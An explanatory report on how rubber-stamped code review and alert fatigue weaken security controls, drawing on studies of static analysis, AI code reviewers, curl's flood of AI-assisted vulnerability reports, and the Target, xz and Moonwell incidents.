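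Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of primary care clinicians to test whether alert fatigue comes from overload or from a gradual loss of sensitivity to the same alert. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders about recommended care when a single visit produced more of them, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The amount of work, such as the number of patients they saw, made no clear difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also didn't decline steadily, as it would if clinicians were losing sensitivity to them. If SOC analysts behave in the same way, removing repeated alerts might improve their attention more than reducing the rest of their workload. The study was observational, though, so patients whose care produced many reminders may have differed in other ways.

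Security alerts differ from drug alerts in ways that limit the comparison. A doctor knows the patient and has to respond to a drug alert before the prescription can go ahead, so nearly every alert gets some answer. An analyst may know little about the computer in question and can leave the alert in the queue indefinitely, so a SOC has no exact equivalent of an override rate. Attackers can also avoid detection by imitating ordinary activity or creating a distraction, a problem that drug alerts don't have.

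### Where the widely quoted numbers come from

Many popular figures about alert fatigue come from surveys by companies that sell security products, or reach readers through those companies' websites. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports one such survey by Vectra, which found that false positives were causing burnout. Axur's *What is alert fatigue in cybersecurity* cites a 2020 Forrester figure of 11,000 alerts a day, 28% of which nobody addressed. It also cites a 2021 survey by the research firm IDC, which found that analysts ignored 23% to 30% of alerts. IBM's *Inbox zero for threat reports* cites a survey by IDC and the security company FireEye, apparently the same one, which found that more than a third of managers and analysts ignore alerts when their queue is full. The two IDC figures aren't interchangeable, because the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of people.

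In his 2024 post *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin collected many of these statistics and called much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless". This is partly because there is no standard for what counts as one alert. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool combined many scanning alerts from the same sender into one. When Yang and colleagues separated them by target, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, although the network activity was the same.

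Surveys can still show that many practitioners feel overwhelmed, and sometimes suggest possible causes. According to Security Magazine, a 2022 report on cloud security found that respondents with ten or more cloud security tools were 67% more likely than those with five or fewer to receive over 1,000 alerts a day. Overlapping tools could explain this, but organisations with more tools may also be larger and receive more alerts for that reason.

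The precise numbers are less reliable. One survey in Chuvakin's list reports an average of 3,832 alerts a day, 62% of them ignored, which leaves 1,456 that somebody presumably handled. According to another item in the list, 78% of professionals need at least 10 minutes on average to investigate an alert. At that speed, 1,456 alerts would keep 30 people busy for an eight-hour day, yet Yang and colleagues describe teams of two to ten as among the most common. A few very large companies may have raised the average, or respondents may have counted alerts that software closed, or that a person closed after a glance.

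## What happens to security warnings about code?

Developers don't act on many of the warnings they receive about source code. These warnings should be easier to clear than the alerts in a security operations center (SOC), because a developer can usually change the code, while a security analyst can't stop strangers from probing the network. But some warnings are wrong or unimportant, some arrive at a bad time, and some projects have more real problems than their developers can fix.

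The number of alerts a team receives depends on how much code it writes, how many flaws the code has, how many tools examine it and how many false alerts each tool raises. Let L be the number of new lines in thousands and v the number of flaws per thousand lines. If a tool detects a share d of the flaws and raises g false alerts per thousand lines, then

alerts from one tool = L × (v × d + g)

and the team's total is the sum over all its tools. Suppose a team writes 20,000 lines a week with one flaw per thousand lines. It runs two tools, and each detects half of the flaws and raises two false alerts per thousand lines. The team then gets 20 × 2 × (0.5 + 2) = 100 alerts a week, of which 20 are real:

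| What changes | Alerts a week | Real alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% more code | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Twice as many flaws per line | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| A third tool like the other two | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Half as many false alerts | 60 | 20 | 33% |

The 30% in the second row is the average rise in lines of code that Chen and Stratton found after companies introduced coding agents. Doubling the flaws adds only a fifth to the total number of alerts, because most of the original alerts were false. A team that looked only at its number of alerts would hardly notice that its code had twice as many flaws. Two tools can also flag the same flaw, so the 20 real alerts in the first row may concern as few as 10 flaws.

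### How often does AI write insecure code?

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, regularly tests whether AI models write secure code. Its July 2026 press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reports that the code passed the security tests 56% of the time, averaged over more than 100 models. That share has barely changed since the previous year's report, although nearly all of the code now compiles. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. The best model passed 68% of the time and the worst 50%.

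The remaining 44% is not a suitable flaw rate for the formula. Veracode's co-founder describes the tasks as ones "where security is needed", so the test leaves out the routine code that makes up much of an ordinary program. A failure rate per task also can't be converted into flaws per line. The press release gives no result for human programmers on the same tasks, so it can't show whether AI-written code is less secure than the code it replaces.

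Veracode tested the models without security instructions or the extra tools and human review that a company might add. In the planted-flaw experiments, a short instruction tripled the share of human reviewers who found a vulnerability. A similar instruction might also help AI models, but Veracode's test wasn't designed to measure that.

Pass rates varied more with the kind of code than with the choice of model. Models passed 63% of the time in Python and 30% in Java. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) puts the pass rate at 15% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The averages don't all seem to cover the same models, because coding models passed 51% of the time and general-purpose models 52%, which can't combine to give an average of 56%.

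Veracode recommends several of its own products in response to these results, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Even so, if the pass rate stayed flat while the amount of code grew, there would be more flaws in total and more alerts.

### What static analysis catches

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested whether static analysis would have warned reviewers about dangerous changes before they merged. They took 815 commits from 92 open-source projects written in C and C++. Each commit had contributed to a vulnerability that somebody later found and catalogued. The researchers then ran five free tools on the commits:

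| Result | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Commits in which one tool, Flawfinder, flagged a vulnerable function | 52% |
| Commits in which at least one of the five tools did | 78% |
| Commits in which none of them did | 22% |
| Warnings in vulnerable functions that had nothing to do with the vulnerability | at least 76% |

The last row weakens the evidence in the first two. The researchers counted a commit as flagged if a tool warned about anything in a vulnerable function, so 52% and 78% are upper limits on how often a warning pointed at the real problem. A developer could have dealt with the warning properly and still left the vulnerability in place.

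The warnings still helped somewhat in deciding where to look. For a reviewer with time for only a quarter of the changed lines, reading the flagged functions first improved recall, the share of vulnerable functions reached, by up to 5.6%. It also reduced the amount of harmless code read before reaching a vulnerable function by up to 13%. These gains are small, and only 38 of the 815 commits involved access control, the kind of flaw on the invoice page.

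Because every commit in the study was dangerous, the results don't show how many alerts the tools would raise on harmless changes, which make up most of a real team's work. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C/C++ Analyzers*, an earlier comparison presented in 2022, gives some idea of the extra checking involved. It tested six tools on 192 known vulnerabilities. Individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools reduced this to between 30% and 69%, but the combinations flagged 15 percentage points more functions. In a program with 1,000 functions, that means another 150 to check.

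### Why developers ignore the warnings

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for a 2013 paper. *SecureReviewer* (2025) still cites those interviews as evidence that developers resist the tools that produce these warnings because they are hard to use and to fit into existing work.

Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers. More than two thirds mentioned false positives, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poorly presented results. Other papers described tools that took hours to set up, interrupted people's work or pointed out a problem without suggesting a fix. In some cases developers used a tool less and less until it no longer served its purpose. These counts reflect what researchers write about, so they are only a rough guide to what bothers developers most.

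The usual remedy for false positives is an ignore list. Once a developer judges a warning false, the tool stops raising it. This saves a lot of repeated work, but an entry on the list can hide a real flaw, just as an exception in a SOC can.

Developers also ignore warnings that are correct. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, list reasons that include not understanding the warning, thinking the fix would be too much work or too risky, and doubting the problem would occur in practice. They therefore count a warning as an "effective false positive" whenever developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the tool was right.

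One of Google's checks warned programmers when they passed too many values to a function that fills in a text template. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as mistaken because the template had as many placeholders as there were values. The warning was right every time, because the function recognised only one kind of placeholder and the programmer had used another. The team added this explanation to the message, and the complaints stopped.

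### A week for fixing bugs at Google

Google's early attempts to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java, didn't go well. In 2006 the company began running it every night and listing the results on a web page. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page.

In May 2009 Google set aside a week for engineers to work through the tool's 9,473 warnings, and hundreds took part. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, which is 16% of those reviewed and 7% of the total. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. A lack of time alone can't explain that result, so hiring more people to work through such a list might help less than a team expects.

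Google later moved its warnings to places where developers were already working. Some became compiler errors, which stop the program from building and must never flag correct code. Others appear as comments during code review, where Google allows up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it turned out to match the limits at other companies.

Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a warning, and both reviewers and authors can click "Not useful". If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the team responsible for the system switches the check off until its author improves it. By January 2018 the system was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and reviewers and authors together clicked "Not useful" about 250 times.

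These numbers suggest that people who responded usually found the warnings helpful. They don't include people who saw a warning and clicked neither button, even though Google's definition of a false positive includes warnings that everyone ignores. The clicks alone therefore can't show whether developers have stopped reading the warnings.

A 10% limit also suits ordinary bugs better than rare, serious vulnerabilities. Google's rule would probably switch off a check that was right only 9% of the time, even though its alerts can be worth investigating when a missed attack would do enough harm.

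### The same tool at Facebook

Facebook had a similar experience with Infer, a tool that looks for crashes and other faults. At first it ran Infer every night on its Android app's code. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the tool's reports were false positives, yet developers fixed almost none of the issues.

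Facebook then ran the same analysis on each change when a developer submitted it for review, and posted the results as comments. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the issues. They said a report about old code forced them to drop what they were doing and remember how something else worked, but during review they already had the code in mind. A comment on a new change was also more likely to reach the right person, since the author of an old fault might have left the company.

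Timing wasn't the only difference. The nightly list covered code that people were already using, so its worst bugs had probably been found in other ways. When Google surveyed its developers, they considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in merged code. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to the worst bugs in merged code having already been found. Facebook's first attempt also involved very few issues, so the exact size of the improvement doesn't mean much.

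For security, Facebook used another tool, Zoncolan, which follows untrusted data through the program to places where it could do harm. The company accepted more false positives here because missing a flaw was worse. To avoid overwhelming developers, it sent only the most reliable warnings straight to the author of the change. Less certain ones went to the security engineer on duty, who could block the change, and the rest went on a list for security specialists.

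In six months, developers and specialists fixed 211 severe flaws that Zoncolan found during review and 122 from the list. People acted on about 80% of its findings overall. A list can evidently work when it is somebody's job to go through it. Facebook was measuring its own tool, but it also found that Zoncolan caught more severe flaws than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders.

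### Are comments from AI reviewers any better?

AI reviewers post their comments during code review, as Infer did, and they can discuss problems that no written rule covers. They might also make up for a shortage of security comments. *SecureReviewer* cites an analysis of 430,000 comments from open-source projects, of which less than 1% concerned security defects. It also cites a study in which language models found more security defects than static analysis did, although their accuracy and grasp of context were still limited.

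In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (April 2026), Chowdhury and Ferdous tried to measure how many of the comments were useful. They used pull requests from AIDev, a collection of coding agents' work. Of the 281 that only bots had commented on, 45% were merged, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

The researchers then examined the 98 bot-only pull requests that someone had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it contained words associated with crashes, security flaws, poor design or similar problems, and checked the matches by hand. By this standard, fewer than a third of the comments were useful in 59 of the pull requests, and at least 80% were useful in 18.

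Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. Their data can't support that, because they didn't count useful comments on the pull requests that merged, and the comments on those may have been just as noisy. People may also have ignored some changes from the start, leaving only bots to comment on them. A keyword count can also miss a good comment such as "Any customer can read this invoice", which describes a serious flaw without using an obvious security term.

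The paper covers more than AI reviewers. The most common bot, which appeared in 36 of the 98 pull requests, belongs to GitHub Advanced Security and posts the results of code scans. On average, 28% of its comments were useful, compared with 20% for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. The paper recommends giving bots narrow tasks such as security checks, and cites a specialised bot whose comments were all useful. But that bot had reviewed only one pull request, and two other security bots scored 20% and 25%.

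Developers' responses to the comments are more informative. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. By Google's definition, most of the agents' comments were effective false positives. Some of the ignored comments may have been correct, and people may find it easier to ignore a bot than a colleague.

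They also quote an industry survey of 609 developers, in which 80% of pull requests reportedly received no human comments once a team used AI review. A person may still have read and approved many of them without commenting. The available evidence suggests that AI reviewers find real problems, but that developers have to pick these out from a larger number of comments they don't act on.

### Worthless reports at curl

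People outside a project can send warnings too, and AI has made these much easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, whose founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about its security work. In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards.

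For most of that time, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg (2026) describes one bad report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. It named a function that didn't exist and included a record of a crash that had never happened. It looked professional, so somebody had to check it before rejecting it.

According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them worked a little better, but not well enough. The project eventually stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as he explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

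The number of reports then fell sharply. Stenberg suspected this was partly because curl had also left HackerOne and begun accepting reports through GitHub, so the effect of ending the payments is hard to isolate. GitHub's system didn't suit the team, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

### Valid reports that nobody has time for

The reports soon resumed, but most were no longer worthless. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities has returned to 15% to 16%, and nearly every report shows signs of AI assistance.

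The other 85% or so weren't vulnerabilities, but many described real problems. In the 11 April 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had arrived that week and that the team had confirmed one. Reports the team rejected as vulnerabilities often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Others were duplicates, because several people had run similar tools on the same code. A 15% confirmation rate is therefore possible whether most of the reports are useful or most are nonsense.

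Better reports can mean more work. In his October slides, Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days to assess, and that good ones take longer. Someone then has to write the fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and prepare a public advisory. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a week, needs three hours to assess each, and needs another ten hours for every real problem:

| Share of reports that are real | Hours of assessment | Hours of repair | Total | Hours that a perfect filter would save |
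| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 10 | 70 | 57 |
| 15% | 60 | 30 | 90 | 51 |
| 60% | 60 | 120 | 180 | 24 |

A project that receives mostly worthless reports can recover nearly all of its time by filtering them out, but even a perfect filter leaves it with more work than it had before if most reports are valid.

Stenberg described the effect on the curl team in *The pressure* (2026). At the end of May, the team had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. He was considering shorter hours because his wife had voiced concern about his workload. By 12 June, 18 were waiting. In July, curl temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

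Companies were also searching curl's code systematically. When Anthropic's Mythos model first scanned it, the curl team confirmed one minor vulnerability out of five claims. In *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, Stenberg reported that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. By then, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

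AISLE did much better by its own account. It sent curl 29 findings in August, and the project judged 28 of them valid. A valid finding can be an ordinary bug, so these figures don't show that AISLE was 20 times as accurate as the others. Six vulnerabilities that AISLE reported got a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, with curl's next release. Stenberg then asked the company for a full review, and AISLE says it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed on 14 October. The claim comes from a press release, but the release includes a statement from Stenberg praising the company's "detailed and accurate findings".

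Most of curl's vulnerabilities are minor. As of May 2026, it had not published one of high severity since October 2023. Stenberg explained that curl had brought that October's release forward by several weeks because a single report revealed a "rather significant flaw". A team that had stopped reading its reports in September because serious flaws were rare could have missed it.

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejected the advice to ignore reports made with AI. He wrote that these reports are typically correct, and that users are no safer if curl ignores a real flaw because of how somebody found it. Some of curl's developers also have contracts that require them to provide secure releases.

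The workload stayed high after the October release. According to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports a day had been arriving, and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting. Even at three hours each, assessing ten reports a day would take 210 hours a week, which is more than five people could do working full time. The team decided to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October. This lets more people help, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix.

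On 5 November, curl received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the email came from an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects, and that a curl maintainer had signed the project up. Anthropic rated 44 of the flaws low severity and one medium. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had still not analysed almost two weeks later. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately, so refusing the scan might only have delayed the work.

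### One flaw, many alerts

When the curl project publishes a vulnerability, everyone who uses curl has to deal with it. The program and its library are part of many other products, with an estimated 30 billion installations. After the October release, a dependency scanner could raise up to 24 alerts for each product that contained an older version.

Most of these alerts would be correct, since the old version does have the flaws. But many would not matter to the product, much like the benign triggers in a SOC. Curl supports many ways of transferring data, and the online shop from the first section might use it only to fetch exchange rates from one trusted website. A flaw in the code for sending email would not harm the shop. To confirm that an alert doesn't matter, someone has to find out whether the shop's program ever runs the faulty code, and whether an attacker could influence the data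 that reaches it.

Counting alerts exaggerates the work in this case. If the shop has 40 separate programs that contain curl, it could receive 960 alerts, one for each of the 24 flaws in each program. At ten minutes per alert, triage would take 160 hours. But installing the new version removes all 24 flaws from a program at once, so the shop needs only 40 updates. If each update and its tests take half an hour, the job takes 20 hours, and nobody has to work out which flaws mattered.

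Many teams use a tool that opens a pull request whenever a new version of a dependency appears. This saves typing, but reviewers with alert fatigue can end up rubber-stamping the updates. The pull request may change only a version number, while the reviewer never sees the thousands of lines that changed in the dependency. A reviewer who receives dozens of these a week has little reason to look further if the tests pass.

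Installing an update usually works out well, because the new version fixes known flaws. But it can also break something the tests don't cover, or contain code that an attacker has added. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which Wadhams and colleagues cite, attackers put malicious code into software updates. Customers who installed them promptly were following ordinary security advice. An old version with a known flaw and a new version that nobody has examined both carry some risk, but an alert about the old version covers only the first risk.

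## How do rubber-stamping and alert fatigue weaken control?

A control is anything an organisation does to prevent or catch a particular kind of harm, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone merges code. Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The design is sound if the control would work when people carry it out properly, and the control operates effectively if they consistently do so. Rubber-stamping and alert fatigue weaken a control's operation without changing its design. Every merge still needs an approval and the scanner still runs, but the team stops fewer dangerous changes.

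Both failures also leave records that look like those of a working control. The invented team of two approves 372 changes a week but reads only 160 of them. If an auditor picks 25 of the approved changes at random and checks each for an approval, all 25 will pass, although the reviewers will have read only about 11. A scanner's log likewise shows that the tool examined every release and raised alerts, but not whether anyone opened them. To test whether the control works, the auditor would have to ask a skilled reviewer to review some of the approved changes again, or trace individual alerts to find out what anyone did about them.

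### What the payment card standard requires

Companies that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, according to *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, a page by the compliance company Bright Defense. The standard requires a review of all custom software before release, to find and correct vulnerabilities. If people do the review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change.

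An assessor reads the company's procedures, looks for evidence that the reviews took place, and interviews staff. In an interview, a reviewer may admit to a lack of time that the records don't show. But none of the listed tests measures how many flaws reviewers catch. A rubber-stamped change can still have a named reviewer, a manager's approval and a date for each. The manager's approval adds little if it only confirms that the reviewer clicked the approve button.

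The standard addresses the quality of review elsewhere. Companies may choose how to meet a stated objective. For manual review, the objective is that nobody can bypass it and that it "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". The accompanying guidance describes code review as tiring, recommends reading small amounts at a time and suggests monitoring reviewers' workload. Companies don't have to follow this guidance, so a company can double each reviewer's load and remain compliant. A company may also rely on automated review alone, in which case the rules about who reviews and who approves don't apply.

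### The alerts at Target

Target's payment systems passed an assessment against an earlier version of this standard two months before thieves entered its network. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the breach. It relies on press reports and expert analyses and predates the end of Target's own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

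| Date in 2013 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September | An assessor certifies Target as compliant |
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software for moving stolen data, and a second tool, FireEye, raises its first alerts |
| 2 December | Stolen data begins to leave the network, and FireEye raises more alerts |
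| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target's staff had two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first transfer of stolen data. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, so stopping the theft depended on somebody reading the alerts and acting.

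The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but they had no figures on how often it did, so alert fatigue is only a possible explanation. The certificate doesn't help settle the question, because an assessor in September could not examine how people would respond in November.

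### The overloaded maintainer of xz

The best-known recent case of an overloaded code reviewer is that of xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, though it only partly fits rubber-stamping. In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby and had more patches than he could handle. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), he apologised for his slow replies and wrote that "my resources are too limited". Several correspondents complained about the delays and urged him to bring in another maintainer. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* notes that many people now believe these correspondents were fake accounts created to pressure him.

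A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless, useful patches in October 2021 and could add code directly by the end of 2022. In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. It let the attacker run any command on some Linux systems without logging in. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after the compromised version had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora.

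The Intercept (2024) explains that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, so nobody rubber-stamped the backdoor itself. Overload had weakened control earlier, when Collin dealt with his backlog by sharing the power to approve code. A later change comes closer to a missed review. Four days after the first compromised release, Tan introduced a small typo that kept xz from ever using Landlock, a Linux security feature. The project's history lists Collin as the committer, so he may have overlooked the typo, but Tan could also have forged the entry.

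Tan also interfered with alerts. In March 2023, Tan changed the settings of an automated testing service so that it sent its bug reports to Tan. In July, Tan switched off one feature of the code during those tests, though that change may have been innocent. When another testing tool correctly reported errors at the entry to the backdoor in March 2024, Tan published a false fix, then altered the malicious files the next day to make the errors stop. The alert did not expose the backdoor because a trusted colleague had offered a plausible explanation for it.

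### What each failure leaves behind

| | Rubber-stamping | Alert fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the team loses | A second judgement on a change before release | The chance to act on something a tool or person has already noticed |
| What evidence remains | A name and a time, with nothing about how closely the reviewer read | The alert, with no response or a hasty dismissal |
| Who is likely to answer for it | The reviewer whose name is on the approval | The team or its managers, unless one person dismissed the alert |
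| When the loss shows | When somebody finds or exploits the flaw, perhaps years later | At once if a backlog builds up, but only after an attack if people dismiss alerts unread |

An approval makes it easy to blame the person who clicked, even if her managers sent her twice as many changes as she could read. An unanswered alert is more embarrassing for the organisation because it proves that it had the information. The Senate staff were able to list the ignored warnings among Target's main failures because the tool had recorded them. This gives a cautious manager a bad reason to switch off a noisy rule, since nobody can later produce an alert that the tool never raised.

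Alert fatigue is easier to repair than rubber-stamping. A team can go back and read last month's unopened alerts. After rubber-stamping, the team has no list of suspicious lines to return to, so somebody has to read the code from the beginning.

### How each failure makes the other worse

A team that stops trusting its reviews may add more automated checks. The security company Black Duck found a 10% increase in custom rules written to catch flaws in AI-generated code, according to ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest enterprise security risk*, though its survey doesn't show that distrust of reviewers was the reason. Each new check also takes up people's time. If the invented team adds a scanner that raises 60 alerts a week, and each takes 10 minutes to triage, the team spends 10 hours that could have gone to 20 proper reviews. It must then rubber-stamp 20 more changes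 or leave the new alerts unopened, and either choice gives it another reason to distrust its checks.

Muting alerts makes approvals more important. When the team switches off the scanner's rule about unsafe file names, reviewers become the only people who might notice that flaw in the invoice page. They may not realise this, because the pull request still shows a green tick, and automation bias makes them likely to trust it. Triagers can also trust approvals too much, dismissing an alert because a colleague has already reviewed the code. That colleague may have approved it because the scan was clean at the time.

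A clean scan can be wrong. In June 2026 a public code repository belonging to the data company Snowflake had a flaw that let anyone run commands on a machine used for the company's automated tasks by opening a bug report with a specially written title. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* reports that GitHub's security scanner had analysed the final version of the pull request without flagging the flaw. Wiz, a security company, found it after five days, and Snowflake found no sign that anyone else had used it. Wiz first blamed Copilot for the faulty lines, then corrected itself. A Snowflake engineer had written them, and Copilot had contributed other parts. It is unclear whether the clean scan made the human reviewers less careful.

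### Exclusions that nobody removes

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measured what happens to exclusions, the exceptions that teams write to quiet noisy rules. It analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers, with contributions from practitioners at many organisations.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 excluded more at the end than at the start, and 37 excluded less. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. When maintainers did withdraw an exclusion, they did so within a year three quarters of the time.

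For example, one rule flags programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's files. Over the years, maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule. Of these, 24 remain, and maintainers replaced the other three with different spellings of the same exclusions. In October 2022, they excluded the entire "Program Files" folder, where Windows keeps most installed applications. The rule includes a request in a comment for users to replace the folder with the exact programs they need to exclude. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and everyone who downloads the rule gets it.

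Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion removes the signal that would lead somebody to reconsider it, because people revisit a rule when it raises an alert they doubt, and an excluded event raises no alert. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test it. Many exclusions may also last because they are still right. A company that keeps the same backup program for ten years has no reason to delete the exclusion for it. The researchers had the rules but no information about the networks that use them, so they could not tell which exclusions had become mistakes.

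Maintainers don't seem to take more care where an exclusion could do more harm. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection for a given attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% of exclusions on other rules. But only eight exclusions in the smaller group had been removed, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Attackers can exploit some exclusions by giving a program a matching name or location. This would work for 64% of the exclusions that name a file or folder, and it requires no special privileges. The exclusions are public, so attackers can look them up, though the study offers no evidence that anyone has done so.

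The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 83% of the exclusions their method had detected were real, which would put the true number of additions nearer to 1,360. The study also doesn't cover the ignore lists of code scanners, and companies may tidy their lists more or less often than public projects do.

### When both checks weaken at once

Take a reviewer and a scanner that each catch half of all flaws, and assume that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely. Together they miss

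0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Now let rubber-stamping reduce the reviewer's share to 15%, and let alert fatigue reduce the share of flaws that people fix because of the scanner to 20%. Together they miss

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

If the amount of code triples and the number of flaws per line stays the same, 100 flaws become 300. The number that escape rises from 25 to 204, about eight times as many. The extra code alone would raise it to 75, and the weaker checks alone would raise it to 68.

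The assumption that the two checks miss flaws independently is generous. The table shows the share of flaws that escape under different amounts of overlap:

| Which flaws the two checks catch | Each catches 50% | They catch 15% and 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never the same flaw | 0% | 65% |
| Overlap only by chance | 25% | 68% |
| One catches nothing that the other misses | 50% | 80% |

Two strong checks benefit greatly from having different blind spots, but two weak ones miss at least 65% of vulnerabilities however well they complement each other. In the last row, with three times the code, escaped vulnerabilities rise from 50 to 240. The increase is less than fivefold only because the team was worse off to begin with.

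Some overlap is likely even if neither check influences the other, because some flaws are hard for both. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and each check catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 10%. Each check still catches 50% overall. But together they miss 1% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% of all flaws instead of 25%. Nearly all the missed flaws are hard ones. Faulty access control, as on the invoice page, is probably one of the hard flaws, since a scanner may find nothing and reviewers at Chromium OS mostly missed it too.

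### One missing multiplication at Moonwell

In February 2026, Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, had a loss that involved code known to be written by AI, unlike the Target and xz cases. Moonwell's borrowers put up tokens as security, and if the value of those tokens falls too far, other users can seize them by repaying part of the debt. One token, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. To get its dollar price, the program had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. A change to the code left that step out, so the platform valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

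Automated traders noticed within minutes. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, and the platform was left with about $1.78 million in debt that the remaining collateral didn't cover. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell developer had submitted the pull request with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) reports that neither Claude nor Copilot flagged the error, the human reviewers missed it, and 99.1% of voters approved the change. The vote may have added little protection, because most voters were probably in no position to find a missing multiplication and may have relied on the reviewers. Rekt also points out that the platform had no automatic test for implausible prices. Such a test could have stopped the release without anyone reading the code.

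The Moonwell case doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the reviewers may have read every line and assumed that the price feed already gave prices in dollars. The error also can't be blamed entirely on AI. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first attributed the flaw to Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) treats the AI's involvement as a contributing factor and makes the same concession. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to a different pricing error in November 2025, so its reviewers had good reason to check for pricing errors.

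### If nothing seems to go wrong

A manager could reply that lighter review does no harm as long as outcomes stay the same. At the company that doubled its output, for example, the share of reverts stayed roughly flat while human review became lighter. If better tools have made up for the lighter review, making people read more would waste their time.

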